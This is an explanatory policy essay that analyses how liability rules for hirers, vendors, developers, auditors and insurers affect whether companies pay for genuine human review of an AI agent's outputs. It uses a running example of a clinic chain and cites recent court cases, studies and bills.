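In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution just because it owns and supervises the subsidiary. It is liable if it ran the polluting plant itself, or in rare cases where a court disregards the legal separation between the companies. Some American courts had previously held parents liable more readily, so the ruling gave parents more new protection in some parts of the country than in others. Pat Akey and Ian Appel used this variation in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) and found that subsidiaries'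 toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained more protection. The increase seems to have come from subsidiaries investing less in reducing pollution, not from higher production.

This fits Sykes's theory, since the subsidiaries became less careful once their richer parents were less likely to have to pay. The effect might be smaller for outsourced oversight, because a hirer has less influence over a vendor than a parent has over a subsidiary whose managers it can appoint. Or it might be larger, because changing a reviewer's quota is much quicker than installing equipment in a factory.

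### Why a hirer might supervise less

Under the American rule on retained control, a chain that keeps control of the quota and the script has to spend an extra $400,000 a year on real review, plus the cost of checking, to be safe from claims.

The chain could instead let the vendor set the pace and write the script, and only read a monthly report. It might then avoid liability without spending anything. The vendor would be the only defendant left, and it would choose nominal review because it has so little to lose. A rule meant to make hirers use their control carefully would then reward the chain for giving up control.

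Remote help for self-driving cars raises the same problem. Waymo closely supervises its vendors' helpers, and that supervision could count against it in court, though few passengers would want Waymo to stop.

Giving up control also carries risks for a hirer. The chain could still be liable for choosing a careless vendor. In England, it would probably owe the patient a non-delegable duty, which doesn't depend on control. It may also lose customers if the service gets worse. The strength of the perverse incentive therefore varies a good deal between countries and industries.

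The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement raises a similar difficulty, because it suggests that a developer that issues updates to fix known risks may be more likely to owe users a duty of care. A&O Shearman think this could discourage updates, but that the risk of not issuing them would usually matter more. A developer that stops fixing faults makes an accident more likely, and would look careless if a court decided it had owed a duty all along.

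One solution is to base liability on whether the hirer could reasonably have controlled the work, instead of whether it did. A chain that could have set a safe quota would then gain no legal protection by leaving the quota to its vendor. If this test applied to everyone, a homeowner would be responsible for a plumber's methods, so it would have to be limited to businesses that use AI in ways that can seriously hurt people.

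### When paperwork counts as care

In theory, a negligence rule can give a hirer a stronger incentive to buy real review than liability without fault. If courts always recognised nominal review as negligent and real review as careful, the chain would expect to pay $600,000 a year with nominal review and nothing with real review. It would buy real review even if checking cost as much as $200,000 a year.

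However, courts don't always know what happened. The chain can show the judge training certificates, a contract that requires human review, and a log with a name beside each approval. If the court accepts these as reasonable care, the chain pays no damages for nominal review, and spending the extra $400,000 on real review would not protect it further. The chain gains from real review only if it expects courts to recognise nominal review more than two-thirds of the time.

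Research on American employment law suggests that paperwork can persuade judges. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions on discrimination and found that, over the decades, judges became more willing to treat the existence of policies and grievance procedures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked. Judges did so most often when ruling on things they could not directly observe. A court would also find it hard to observe whether a reviewer really read a prescription.

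Courts could require better evidence, such as the time spent on each case and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. A chain that had never tested its reviewers would then find it hard to prove that they were any good. But a small clinic that couldn't afford a sophisticated logging system might fail to meet this standard even if its pharmacist read every prescription carefully.

### Liability without fault for the hirer

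US lawmakers are deciding how much to rely on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But American courts have set few precedents on whether an AI agent's developer or the company that deploys it should pay for damage the agent causes.

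The case for making the hirer pay damages without proof of fault is that the hirer chooses the vendor, sets the budget and can usually pay more than the vendor. Under this rule, the hirer would gain nothing by giving up control or collecting certificates. It could also choose the cheapest way to prevent accidents, such as a program that blocks tenfold overdoses, without worrying that a court would expect a person in the loop.

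A theoretical model supports this rule in some circumstances. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a physician, who decides whether to use an AI and then whether to spend effort verifying its answer. The AI's developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, and the expert can't see the amount. If the expert is liable, the expert has the right incentive to verify, but the developer has no reason to invest. If the developer is liable, it invests more, but the expert has less reason to verify, although concern for patients and professional reputation may still provide some.

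De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable is better only when it leads to verification that matters a great deal. Once the AI is accurate enough, society can do without the verification, and making the developer liable improves the AI further. In the running case, if the agent's dangerous errors became ten times rarer, real review would save only $45,000 a year in expected harm and would no longer be worth its $400,000 cost. In the paper's model, a developer may also invest less in accuracy when people become better at supervising its AI.

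The experts in the model do their own checking. A hirer that outsources the checking also has to find out whether its vendor does it, so making the hirer liable probably helps less than in the model.

The main objection is that the rule depends on injured people making claims. Real review saves the chain $450,000 only if the chain would have to pay for every accident. If it expects to pay for fewer than eight in nine accidents, the saving falls below $400,000 and the chain goes back to nominal review. Many patients would never know that an AI had changed their dose. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, found that most patients injured by negligence never filed a claim. Punitive damages could make up for some of the missing claims, but courts usually reserve them for conduct much worse than carelessness.

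It may also seem unfair to make a careful hirer pay. Even with real review, the chain expects to pay $150,000 a year for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Supporters can reply that the injured patient is no more to blame than the chain, and that the chain can spread the cost over all its patients.

### Liability for the vendor alone

Holding only the vendor liable makes most sense when the vendor is a large specialist that can pay for its mistakes. It hires and trains the reviewers, so it knows more about their work than its clients do. It can also develop a good screen or test once and use it for all its clients. A large medical laboratory is in roughly this position when a small clinic sends it samples.

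The main objection is that many vendors are not like this, and the rule would lead hirers to choose the ones with the least to lose. The rule would also protect a hirer that set an impossible quota. Critics have made a similar complaint about clause 10 of the Kenyan bill on outsourced workers. A minimum asset requirement of $2.7 million would solve the numerical problem in the running case, but it would keep out small vendors that do good work.

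### Liability for both companies

If the chain and the vendor are jointly and severally liable, the patient can collect the full $3 million from either of them. The companies then divide the loss between themselves. The patient doesn't have to work out which company was more at fault, and if the vendor can't pay its share, the chain bears that loss instead of the patient.

Several recent proposals would make more than one company liable for harm caused by AI:

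- The Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill* (2026) would authorise joint and several liability along the chain of companies behind a harmful frontier model.
- Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a 2026 proposal that would do so when a developer and a deployer had both contributed to the harm, and would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable.
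- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports.

A discrimination case shows that a supplier can already face a claim alongside its customers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected each time. In July 2024, a federal judge let his lawsuit against Workday proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The National Law Review describes this as the first such ruling about an AI vendor. The ruling doesn't establish that Workday discriminated against anyone.

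Making two companies liable doesn't double the incentive, because they still share a single loss. Suppose there were no cap, and the vendor always paid its $500,000 and the chain paid the other $2.5 million. Real review would save the vendor $75,000 a year and the chain $375,000. Neither saving covers the extra $400,000 that real review costs, so the companies would have to share it. If the chain raised the vendor's fee by $350,000, each would be $25,000 better off, before the cost of checking.

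The main objection is that a company with a small share of the blame may have to pay nearly everything because it is the only one with money. An external evaluator that made a minor mistake could owe $3 million if the chain and the vendor were both insolvent. A compromise, which De Chiara and colleagues attribute to Hay and Spier, is to make the company closest to the harm pay first and to charge a company further back only for the shortfall. Hay and Spier were writing about product users and manufacturers, but the idea would suit vendors and hirers too.

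Some proposals concentrate liability on the developer instead. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes a 2025 federal bill that would let deployers ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent, unless the deployers were independently liable. That exception is important for oversight because, without it, a clinic could ignore its reviewers' work and still ask to be dismissed whenever the agent's developer was available and solvent.

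### Protection for developers that pass an outside check

A different approach is to reduce the liability of developers that let an approved outside body check their AI. The best argument for it is that a check can prevent harm, whereas lawsuits come afterward and take years. Few checks are mandatory now, so legal protection could persuade developers to volunteer. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted this idea in several states, told Axios that developers would meet a heightened standard of care in return for some protection from liability (*Bill spotlight*, 2025).

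California's SB 813 began as a strong version of this bargain. Under the bill's March 2025 text, certification by a private body was a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence covered both the developer of a certified AI and companies that used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the developer.

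Under this version, the chain in the running case would have saved nothing by buying real review. The committee's staff warned of a "check-the-box" approach, in which companies do only what certification requires. They also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, which is a realistic fear given what happened when plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself.

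Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, agreed to weaken the defence to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The bill didn't pass that year. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no presumption. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

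By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't require anyone to have an audit. In November, Governor Newsom released a roadmap for carrying out the state's new AI laws. Fathom (2026) welcomed the roadmap and said it reflected many of Fathom's recommendations.

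Even inconclusive evidence can affect a hirer's decision. Suppose the chain thinks that a court would recognise its nominal review as negligent nine times in ten, and that showing the court a good audit of the agent would reduce this to six in ten. Its expected damages under nominal review would fall from $540,000 a year to $360,000, and $360,000 is less than the cost of real review. Judges can avoid this effect by asking what the audit covered, because an audit of the agent is poor evidence of how fast the vendor's reviewers worked.

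Ohio's House Bill 628 is closer to the original bargain. It would create a presumption against liability if a licensed verifier had checked the AI for the kind of risk that caused the injury (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). To overcome the presumption, the injured person would have to prove that the defendant engaged in listed conduct, such as reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier or breaking a condition of the verification, and that this caused the injury. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

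Ordinary negligence is not on the list, so if the chain carelessly set a quota of 400 changes an hour, the patient might lose even with good evidence of the quota. But a verifier could make one minute per review an express condition of its approval. A chain that broke the condition would lose its protection, so the Ohio bill could reward real oversight if verifiers required it. Verifiers would have a reason to be strict. If an AI that a verifier had approved caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was licensed to prevent, the state's attorney general would have to revoke its licence or give it a chance to correct the problem. The bill was introduced in December 2025 and had not advanced as of February 2026.

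The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would limit the liability of verifiers, licensed organisations that would assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. If such a disaster happened, people could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it had assessed proved to be inadequately protected, but not if it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. Two House committees received the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending.

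Other states have been more cautious. The Virginia General Assembly asked its technology commission to study independent verification and report by 1 November 2026 (*CHAPTER 426*). Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the measure as enacted. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would create a licence for verifiers.

The main objection to any legal protection of this kind is that the checks may not be good enough to justify it. Reliable tests are lacking, and it is hard to predict how people will use a system, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out. The agent in the running case passed its external evaluation, but the accident depended on a quota that the evaluator may never have seen.

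### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could combine any of these rules with a requirement to carry insurance. Suppose the vendor needed $3 million of cover. An insurer that could tell real review from nominal review would charge a vendor at least $150,000 a year if it provided real review and at least $600,000 if it didn't. At those minimum premiums, a vendor that provided real review would spend $50,000 less a year, even after paying for the review.

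If the insurer can't tell the two vendors apart, it has to charge them the same premium. A vendor then gains nothing from real review and no longer risks its own $500,000. Shavell likewise concluded in a 2005 article that compulsory insurance can solve the judgment-proof problem if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can reduce care if they can't.

An insurer may be able to check a vendor more cheaply than a hirer can, because it can develop one set of planted errors and use it on many vendors. But Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to make their customers safer, partly because competitors can copy what an insurer learns about preventing losses.

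Evidence from other industries is fairly encouraging. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to provide financial security for environmental damage. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

A 2011 study by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared ways of paying for leaks from underground fuel tanks. When one state closed its public fund and owners had to buy private insurance, which charged more for riskier tanks, the frequency of costly leaks fell by more than 20%. But an insurer can look up a tank's age and materials, while it would have to test a vendor's reviewers repeatedly to know how good they were.

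A law requiring vendors to carry insurance would also have to address AI exclusions. A vendor could hold a $3 million policy that covered none of its reviewers' mistakes about an AI's output, so the law would need to require coverage for those mistakes. If no insurer would sell such a policy, the requirement would in effect ban outsourcing the review, and the clinic chain would have to employ the reviewers itself.
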